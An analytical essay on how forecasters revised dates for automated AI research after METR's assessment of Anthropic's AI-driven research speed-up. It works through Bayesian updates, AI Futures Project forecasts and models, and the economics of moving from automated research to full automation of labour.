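Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their forecast dates for automated AI research much earlier, in one case by about three years. Other readers of the assessment changed their forecasts slightly or not at all. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the effect of new evidence depends on what someone expected beforehand and how much they trust the measurement.

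A forecaster can make the revision in five steps:

1. Write down what the old forecast implied about the new measurement, preferably before seeing the result.
2. Work out how surprising the result is on each view of AI progress worth taking seriously.
3. Allow for the chance that the measurement is wrong.
4. Update the probability of each view and recalculate the date.
5. Check that no evidence counts twice.

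It helps to write down what one expects before seeing the result, because afterwards almost anything looks like what one expected all along. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. His *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what progress up to 2027 would need to look like for the prediction to be likely, and explains why he doubted it. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted what people would see before then.

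METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters said in advance how certain results would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%, both higher than their forecasts without that result. But they thought they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research skills, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

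### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster is considering two views. On the fast view, AI is already speeding up its own development a lot, while on the slow view it isn't yet. She gives the fast view a 20% chance. She thinks AI-attributable acceleration has a 60% chance of reaching 1.7x or more by November 2026 if the fast view is right, and a 4% chance if the slow view is right.

If a perfect measurement then shows an acceleration of at least 1.7x, her probability for the fast view becomes

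$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.04} = \frac{0.12}{0.152} \approx 79\%.$$

This is often easier with odds. She started with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the fast view. The result is 15 times as likely if the fast view is right as if the slow one is, so the odds become 15 to 4.

No real measurement is perfect. Suppose that when the true acceleration is below 1.7x, the measurement would still show 1.7x or more 30% of the time. Such a result is then possible in two ways on each view, and the chances of seeing it are

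$$\text{fast: } 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72, \qquad \text{slow: } 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.3 = 0.328.$$

The result is now only 2.2 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view, so her probability of the fast view rises from 20% to 35%. If the slow view is right, nearly nine in ten results this high would be false alarms.

| Chance of a false alarm | Probability of the fast view after the result |
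|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 28% |

When the slow view makes a result this unlikely, even a small chance that the measurement is wrong matters a great deal. The forecaster should probably spend less time refining the 4% figure and more time estimating how often such measurements are wrong.

Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of METR's assessment. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total pace of 1.3x, and Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. An outsider should therefore assume a higher false-alarm rate than METR's staff do, and can reasonably end up with a slower forecast than theirs even after starting with the same one.

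The forecaster should also check whether she would have lowered her probability for the fast view, from 20% to about 9%, if the measurement had shown less than 1.7x. If not, she isn't justified in raising it after a result of 1.7x or more.

To get a new date for the milestone, she needs to know what each view implies about its timing. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2028 is 70% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. Her overall estimate was 22% before the measurement. It rises to 57% if she treats the measurement as perfect, but only to 31% if she allows for the 30% false-alarm rate.

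Suppose she has settled on 35% for the fast view and then reads that the AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the project's revision, so her 35% already reflects most of the evidence behind it. She should move further only to the extent that the project had other evidence or understood METR's better than she did. If she instead treated the project's forecast as a second measurement as good as METR's, she would go up to 55% and count much of the same evidence twice.

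### The AI Futures dates up to August 2026

The AI Futures Project is a good case study because it has published its forecasts repeatedly and usually explained the changes. The table follows its two longest-serving forecasters. Before November 2026, the dates are medians for an Automated Coder (AC), except Lifland's first, which is for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
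|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New modelling |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, and a lower requirement for AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and some new data |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment |

The series starts with the scenario *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", summarises a scenario in which coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. A co-author explained in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the scenario's timeline was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028.

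The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date, and it can be years earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the other 65% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is after 2028. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the authors later complained that newspapers had exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved by comparing their old modes with their new medians.

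In November 2025, as Kokotajlo's dates were getting later, the critic Gary Marcus went further and declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That doesn't follow from a later median, because a person who thinks AGI probably won't arrive this decade can still give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2029.

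#### A change of model

According to the AI Futures Project, the delay of three to five years in the December 2025 model came mainly from better modelling of how AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo commented on the project's blog that his own forecast had moved by about two years, from 2027 to 2029, which is less than readers had been quoting.

A new model can be a good reason to change a forecast even if nothing in the world has changed, just as finding an arithmetic mistake would be. But if a few modelling choices can move the date by three to five years, the forecast should be at least that uncertain, even if the model's own range is narrower.

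Kokotajlo also wrote that he was eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, so that he could compare them with the model's predictions. That would have been an ideal use of the model, because it had produced numerical predictions before anyone had measured the speedup.

#### Faster time horizons

Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80%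 time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the faster trend from that of the lower requirement. In April 2026, late 2029 was about 43 months away, which is 7.8 doublings at 5.5 months each. At four months each, those doublings take 31 months and end in November 2028. Lowering the requirement by a factor of three removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which gives May 2028. The full model is more complicated, but this comes close to Kokotajlo's new median. On this calculation, about two-thirds of his revision came from the faster trend and a third from a new judgement about what an AC needs.

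Opus 4.6 affected both parts. Its measured time horizon was evidence about the trend, while its usefulness could separately show that an AI with a given horizon can do more than Kokotajlo had thought. But if he was impressed mainly because it could do long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

He and Lifland gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than the two of them did, but not much, because plenty of other researchers expected it later. If nobody at the companies had thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would have been stronger evidence for a later date.

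#### A different question

In August 2026, Kokotajlo again moved his median about half a year earlier, and so did Lifland. Brendan Halstead, in his first published forecast, gave a median of January 2029. The ranges around these medians were very different. Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.

The project also clarified its forecasts, which from August assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admit that their supplementary notes had implied that their earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although they hadn't thought much about this and some of them had explicitly ignored slowdowns. A forecaster could therefore give an earlier date in August without expecting an AC to exist any sooner.

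All three adjusted the model's output. Lifland made his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because training data might become scarce. He had also chosen a later date than the model's for *AI 2027*. The model's estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030, which by August he thought looked more accurate. Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

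### A model with three parameters

The August update also introduced a model simple enough to run on a calculator. It starts from coding uplift, $U$, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The gain from AI is then $U - 1$, and the model assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a constant rate until it is large enough for an AC:

$$\text{time to AC} = D \times \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

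Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a required uplift of 20x for AC, and a doubling time $D$ of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues get a date of May 2028 for AC.

The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x answer, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If it had arrived when the trend predicted, the rise would have taken about a year, giving a doubling time of 3.5 months and an AC date of November 2027.

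| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.5x | 20x | 5 months | October 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | September 2028 |

(The full AI Futures Model gives 32x as the uplift at AC in the median case. The authors use a lower figure here because the full model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people.)

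Constant exaggeration in staff surveys affects the model's forecast fairly little. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is unaffected, and correcting the present gain delays AC by only one doubling time. The forecast is much less reliable if the exaggeration grows, for instance because staff get more enthusiastic with every release.

A forecaster can check the trend against the October polls at Anthropic, which gave an uplift of about 12x. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. A rise from 6x to 12x takes the gain from 5 to 11, which is 1.1 doublings. If "a few months" means three or four, the doubling time was about three months, closer to 3.5 than to five. But these were informal polls about different models, so a forecaster shouldn't give them much weight.

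Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought progress was slower than the surveys implied. That's sensible for his own forecast, but anyone who then averages the three forecasts will count Lifland's and Greenblatt's views twice. Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift parameters for the full model. The authors say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they otherwise tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. If an old forecast influences a model's inputs, the model's agreement with that forecast is not new evidence for it.

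### The November revision

In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They considered many kinds of evidence, but METR's assessment influenced them most.

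They took AI to be speeding up progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

#### Keeping only the runs that match

The project updated its model by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's figure. This is the same calculation as in the worked update, but with thousands of views instead of two. In the runs it kept, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months away.

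The project then also required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. This made the date later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7x in November had climbed more steeply. A rise from 1.1x in May to 1.7x in November means the gain from AI grew sevenfold in six months, doubling about every two months. A rise from 1.2x means the gain grew only 3.5-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. Both paths are at 1.7x in November, but the steeper one is much higher by spring.

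Filtering is less reliable when few runs match the evidence. If fewer than 4% of runs reach 1.7x, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 remain, and they come from the edges of the parameter ranges. Forecasters usually think hard about their medians and much less about what the world would be like if several parameters were extreme at once.

The surviving runs also reach 1.7x only in ways the model allows, and Anthropic may have reached it differently. In most of these runs, AI already had a lot of research taste by September 2026, typically as much as a median human researcher. SAR depends on research taste, so these runs are already well on the way to it. If Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from fast coding directed by people with good taste, SAR could come much later than February.

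In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly speeding up research by assisting people. Taste on checkable tasks also may not carry over to choosing a research direction, which can take months to prove right or wrong.

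#### When the measurement may be wrong

Filtering on 1.7x also treats the figure as exact. A better method would keep all the runs and weight each one by how likely METR would have been to arrive at its figure if that run were true. The table shows how much this can matter, using made-up numbers in which a true acceleration of 1.7x or more has a prior probability of 4%.

| True acceleration due to AI | Chance beforehand | Chance that METR estimates about 1.7x | Chance afterwards |
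|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 1.3x | 40% | 15% | 42% |
| 1.5x | 16% | 30% | 33% |
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 40% | 11% |

METR is eight times as likely to estimate 1.7x if the true value is 1.7x as it is if the true value is 1.1x. But 1.3x is still the most likely value, because it was so much more likely before METR's estimate. A forecaster who trusted the old model would conclude that METR had probably overestimated, and would revise much less than the project did.

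But the old model could be wrong. It gave this result a probability of less than 4%, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as the measurement, and it had much less direct evidence behind it than METR did. Changes to the modelling alone had also moved its dates by years. I would be uneasy about any method that used such a model to reject findings based on eleven weeks of access to a company's data. But if the model was wrong about November, it would be just as strange to trust its forecast for everything afterward.

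#### Other ways to get a date

The project compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7x in November | February 2027 | AI's contribution keeps speeding up progress |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but doesn't rise |
| Research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
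| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues without further speed-up |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software improvements alone can sustain acceleration |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate and growth is exponential |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty about the parameters and the other doesn't. For uplift per index point, the later date is based on the staff's own account of how much AI was helping a year ago. The earlier date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help then, which makes the trend steeper because the whole speed-up would have happened within a year.

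The straight-line method is the most useful check on the filtered model because it doesn't depend on AI speeding up research any further. It still gives a date in 2027. A forecaster who rejects the feedback loop could therefore expect SAR that year because progress has been faster than it used to be, but they would have to accept the project's estimates of how much research taste AI has now and how much SAR requires.

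Most of these methods give 2027, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR considered Anthropic's benchmark scores and staff surveys when making its estimate. If Anthropic's internal scores exaggerate how much its models have improved, that one error could make several of these dates too early. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, so anyone who doubts that should give its date less weight.

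The dates also don't account for deliberate slowdowns, so anyone who thinks one is likely should assign a lower probability to SAR in 2027.

#### What the model got wrong

The forecasters looked for errors in both the model's parameters and its structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and couldn't reach strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is just short of the AC threshold.

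In December 2025, the project lowered its estimate of how much AI at this stage speeds up research. If the actual speed-up is larger than the model allowed, the project lowered the estimate too far. The last steps to SAR could still be hard, as they are in the model. Correcting the estimate would make the forecast date for SAR earlier, though not necessarily by as much as filtering does.

### How Greenblatt moved from 15% to almost 30%

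Greenblatt made a large revision months before METR's assessment. In the spring of 2026, he raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his reasons in unusual detail. ("SWE" is short for software engineering.)

His odds rose from about 1:5.7 to about 1:2.4, so he was treating the new evidence as roughly 2.3 times as likely if automation was coming by 2028 as if it wasn't. That's close to the 2.2 in the worked example with a 30% false-alarm rate, so nearly doubling a probability of 15% takes only moderately strong evidence.

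One reason was that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. Several such models in a row were harder to dismiss as luck than one would have been. He also expected companies to use substantially more computation for training in 2026.

The other main reason was AI's performance on tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and thirty years. The agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each. An agent on such a project can write its own tests and keep revising the program to pass more of them, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was around twenty times as long.

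He didn't go above 30% because most AI research isn't like this. Experiments can be expensive, and somebody has to decide which are worth running. When he gave his agents a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thought that AI's taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, and that matching top human researchers would take at least several years at the current rate.

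Greenblatt drew two conclusions from the usefulness of AI. It was a sign that full automation was closer, and it meant that AI would speed up research in the meantime. A forecaster can count both, because one fact can have two consequences. Double counting would mean raising the probability because agents had completed huge software projects, then raising it again after reading that someone else's agents had completed the same kind of project for the same reason.

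METR's figure was probably a surprise to him too. thezvi reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### Forecasters who hardly moved

Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's assessment because he had already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. METR's figure of 1.9x was about what someone who believed the companies would have expected. He argued that people who made large revisions in November should mostly have made them earlier.

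Zvi's forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* was still slower than the AI Futures Project's. He put SAR in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thought the project had revised its forecast in the right direction, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. Small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the forecast date a lot.

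His argument for updating earlier works only if the companies' statements deserved that much trust. Anthropic has reasons to want investors to believe that its progress is fast, and outsiders couldn't check its internal scores. A forecaster who gave little weight to Anthropic's claims in September and more weight to METR's in November wasn't necessarily slow to update, because METR had seen evidence that the public hadn't.

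Some people also gave METR's assessment little weight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who thought it was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. The article also notes that critics have questioned whether METR can be a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. For this sceptic, the measurement is prone to false alarms, so even a startling number should change the forecast little. Cotra, who was far more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

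Releasing the redacted evidence could change the sceptic's forecast as well as Cotra's. In the worked example, evidence that cut the chance of a false alarm from 30% to 10% would raise the probability of the fast view from 35% to 54% without changing METR's estimate. If the evidence proved weak, the forecaster should move back towards 20%.

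## From automated AI research to an automated economy

If the forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) moves earlier, how far the date for full automation of labour should move depends on how long other kinds of work take to automate after AI research, and on whether AI shortens that time. An AI that can run a research programme may still be unable to run a law firm, and it would need a robot to mend a roof.

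The time after SAR has three parts. AI has to become able to do all other cognitive work, machines have to become able to do physical work better and more cheaply than people, and the economy has to put them to use. Full automation of labour comes at the end of the second part, and the actual replacement of workers comes after the third, the adoption lag.

### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster expects SAR at the start of 2030, the automation of all cognitive work three years later, and the automation of all other work fifteen years after that. She therefore expects full automation of labour in 2048. She then sees new evidence and moves her date for SAR to the middle of 2027.

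| Assumption | SAR | All cognitive work | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | Start of 2030 | 2033 | 2048 |
| Earlier SAR, same lags | Mid-2027 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2045 |
| Earlier SAR, lags of 1.5 and 10 years | Mid-2027 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2039 |

The last date is nine years earlier than the first, but only two and a half of those years come from the earlier SAR. The other six and a half come from the shorter lags, which METR's assessment of Anthropic didn't measure. (If adoption took a further ten years, actual replacement would come in 2058 in the original forecast and 2049 in the fastest one. In practice, firms would adopt some machines long before machines could do everything.)

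Keeping the lags fixed looks like the cautious choice, but it can still move the date too far. It treats robotics as if nobody could make progress on it until SAR arrives. Suppose instead that at the start of 2027, $N$ years of work remain at the present pace before machines can do every job, and that SAR makes this work go $s$ times as fast. If SAR arrives $T$ years after the start of 2027, full automation takes

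$$T + \frac{N - T}{s}$$

years in total. Bringing SAR forward by one year then brings full automation forward by only $1 - 1/s$ years. With $N = 39$ and $s = 2$, SAR at the start of 2030 gives 2048, as before, but SAR in mid-2027 gives the autumn of 2046. If AI researchers are no help with robots, $s$ is 1 and the date doesn't move at all.

For the same 39 years of work to be finished in 2039, $s$ has to be about 3.3. The forecaster therefore has to change her mind about both when SAR arrives and how much it helps everyone else. A faster loop in AI research is some evidence that SAR will help more, since the loop could soon produce AI much better than SAR. But SAR would start with fewer chips, robots and recordings of people at work in 2027 than in 2030, and this could lengthen the lags.

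### Why the lags might shrink

The cognitive lag could last only months. The AI Futures forecasters expected SAR in 2027 and thought AI might well beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. An AI that can plan a research project, write the code and explain the results already has many of the skills of an accountant or a lawyer.

People tend to underestimate how much a job involves. In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tested agents on three tasks from their own job: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The writer gave AI an even chance of doing each task by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job by then. If AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions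 during the conversation. The writer expected people to keep doing such remaining work for a few more years. That fits a cognitive lag of three years better than one of three months, although the writer was mostly extending recent trends, and automated researchers could make progress faster than those trends imply.

The case for a shorter physical lag depends on cheap research labour. If a company could run millions of AI researchers, it could have some of them design better robot hands, cheaper motors and more realistic simulations for training robots. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that there would be strong incentives to direct this research at whatever was limiting production. If AI made legal advice almost free and plumbers stayed scarce, people would spend a larger share of their money on plumbing, and automating it would be very profitable.

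Investment could also shorten the lag. Companies that automated office work would have large profits to invest, and governments might pay for the rest. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competition between countries will push them to automate strategic research first, including chip design and military technology. This competition would probably speed up progress on factories and robots in general more than the automation of care homes.

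### What research can't easily speed up

Robots have no equivalent of the enormous stock of written work that language models learned from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines need data specific to each task and get it only as a by-product of doing the work. Data for building financial models, for example, doesn't train a surgical robot. In this model, adoption is part of what makes robots more capable, because robots that a firm keeps out of its kitchens can't learn to cook there.

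In their model, automation can start quickly, but the last tasks always take a long time to automate. Unless the economy accumulates more capital, people's share of tasks eventually falls as a power of time. If it falls in proportion to $1/t$ and is 10% after ten years, it is still 5% after twenty years and 1% after a hundred. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply, so the economy falls short of full automation on the usual definition.

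Whether automated AI research leads to an automated economy depends largely on how much data from one task helps with another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of related tasks connect the whole economy, it automates completely in the long run, whatever the model's other parameters. They also describe a case in which a core of closely related sectors automates quickly, but weak links to other sectors leave most work to people. Software and AI research look like such a core, since training on millions of coding sessions teaches an AI a good deal about accountancy but very little about hanging a door.

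Automating the whole economy also requires building robots. Labour is fully automatable once a robot could do each job for less than a worker, even if there aren't enough robots to replace every worker. But robots usually get cheap when factories make a lot of them. If factories make a million capable robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made a billion after ten years. If output doubles every two years, making a billion takes about seventeen years. AI can improve the design of the factories, but people or machines still have to build them.

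Regulation and a preference for human service mostly affect adoption. A machine may be able to prescribe drugs even if a licensed doctor must sign every prescription and patients want to talk to a person. Studies rate teachers as highly exposed to AI, but forecasters in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts about American jobs, expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect warehouse jobs, which the same studies rate as safe, to start disappearing by 2035 as robots improve.

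Automated research could still help with physical work, but these obstacles limit how quickly. Better algorithms might let a robot learn from a tenth of the data, but the time needed to collect that data, test the robot around people and build the next factory would shrink less. A forecaster who moves SAR two and a half years earlier has good reason to move full automation one to three years earlier, but would need separate evidence about robots to move it nine years earlier.

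### Growth when every task is needed

The speed of the later steps also depends on economic growth, because a fast-growing economy can afford more robots and research. Many economists expect growth to stay modest even with very capable AI, because they think the slowest tasks in production hold back the rest.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write this as

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

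where $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume that $\sigma$ is below 1, so that every task is essential. If one task stays at its old level and all the others become infinite, output is still finite. They call the tasks "weak links". A restaurant with unlimited free food and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can manage.

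The model gives a simple formula for extreme automation. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share $c$ of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

| Share made infinitely productive | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
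| One third (roughly, cognitive labour) | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 95% | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

Infinitely good software adds about 2% to GDP when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Infinitely productive cognitive labour, on which Jones and Tonetti guess the economy spends a third of GDP, adds less than a fifth at their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3. (They print 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

The calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double and the same model would give a gain of about 48%, which is still far from explosive growth. The choice of $\sigma$ matters more, especially as automation nears completion, and Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3 is based on past data. With 95% of the economy automated, the economy would be four times as rich if $\sigma$ were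 0.3, but unrecognisable if it were 0.75.

In this model, growth can be slow even after most work has been automated. Machines could do 95% of all tasks perfectly while output rose only 3.6-fold. A forecast of modest growth is therefore weak evidence against early automation of cognitive work. It is stronger evidence against a short physical lag, because it implies that the economy won't have vastly more to spend on the last steps.

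#### Letting the automation continue

Charles Jones had already modeled automation with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. According to Jones and Tonetti, bottlenecks may restrain growth in that 2019 model, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The newer paper adds machines that improve over time and estimates how fast they have improved.

In American private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most of the benefit of this faster growth came from giving machines more tasks. If machines had continued to do only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened.

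In the simulation, output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If people keep even 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

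The historical data also suggest roughly what "business as usual" would mean for full automation. In the paper's estimates, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving about every forty years. At that rate it would reach 1% in the 2190s. These shares are much less certain than they look, because Jones and Tonetti got their automation rates through what they call a "heroic measurement", asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated.

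Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. SAR may remove this weak link, since deciding what to compute is part of what it would do. The more durable examples in Jones's paper with Tonetti are physical or personal, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

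Critics object mainly to how the model treats research. Coey points out that it has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so nobody can aim research at a bottleneck, and better AI can't improve AI in particular. It also has no digital workers, who could multiply much faster than people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the paper's fastest scenario, mostly because it forecasts earlier automation. The economy would double in under six years at 13% growth and in under three at 30%.

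The critics are right that a model fitted to seventy years of earlier automation, such as tractors and spreadsheets, can't show what happens when machines do the research, as they would with SAR. But, as Coey admits, the critics haven't produced a model in which bottlenecks vanish, and digital workers can't do physical jobs such as wiring a house. The weak-link model is most useful for deciding what to measure. A robot that can do electrical work in an unfamiliar building would be more progress toward full automation than another jump in coding ability.

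### Whether research goes first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research isn't the main route to an automated economy. If that's right, moving SAR earlier matters less. American output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and the paper estimates that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

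Companies also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. It grants that the ratio would fall to two if all productivity growth came from R&D. It also accepts that a technology used only to automate R&D would probably add a few percentage points to annual growth, but claims that using it everywhere would add more.

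Its other argument is that research is hard to automate. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, AI could do only one this way. By the time AI can do all these tasks, Epoch AI expects it to have taken over many jobs that are more routine. The public would therefore see waves of job losses well before any dramatic acceleration in science.

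This argument suits medical science better than AI research, which is mostly digital. For AI research, Epoch AI relies instead on the shortage of computing power for experiments. It notes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity and depended equally on thinking and computing, even unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about five times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a similar formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, which raises the limit to about thirty times the present pace.

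The Effective Altruism Forum post makes the more practical objection that AI companies can choose what to automate first, so forecasts that research will be automated first may come true because the companies believe them. In an online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a critic asked about benefits such as curing all disease, which people might value far more than the rise in GDP suggests. The author who replied agreed that AI would eventually match people at practically everything, but thought this was compatible with most of the value coming from broad automation.

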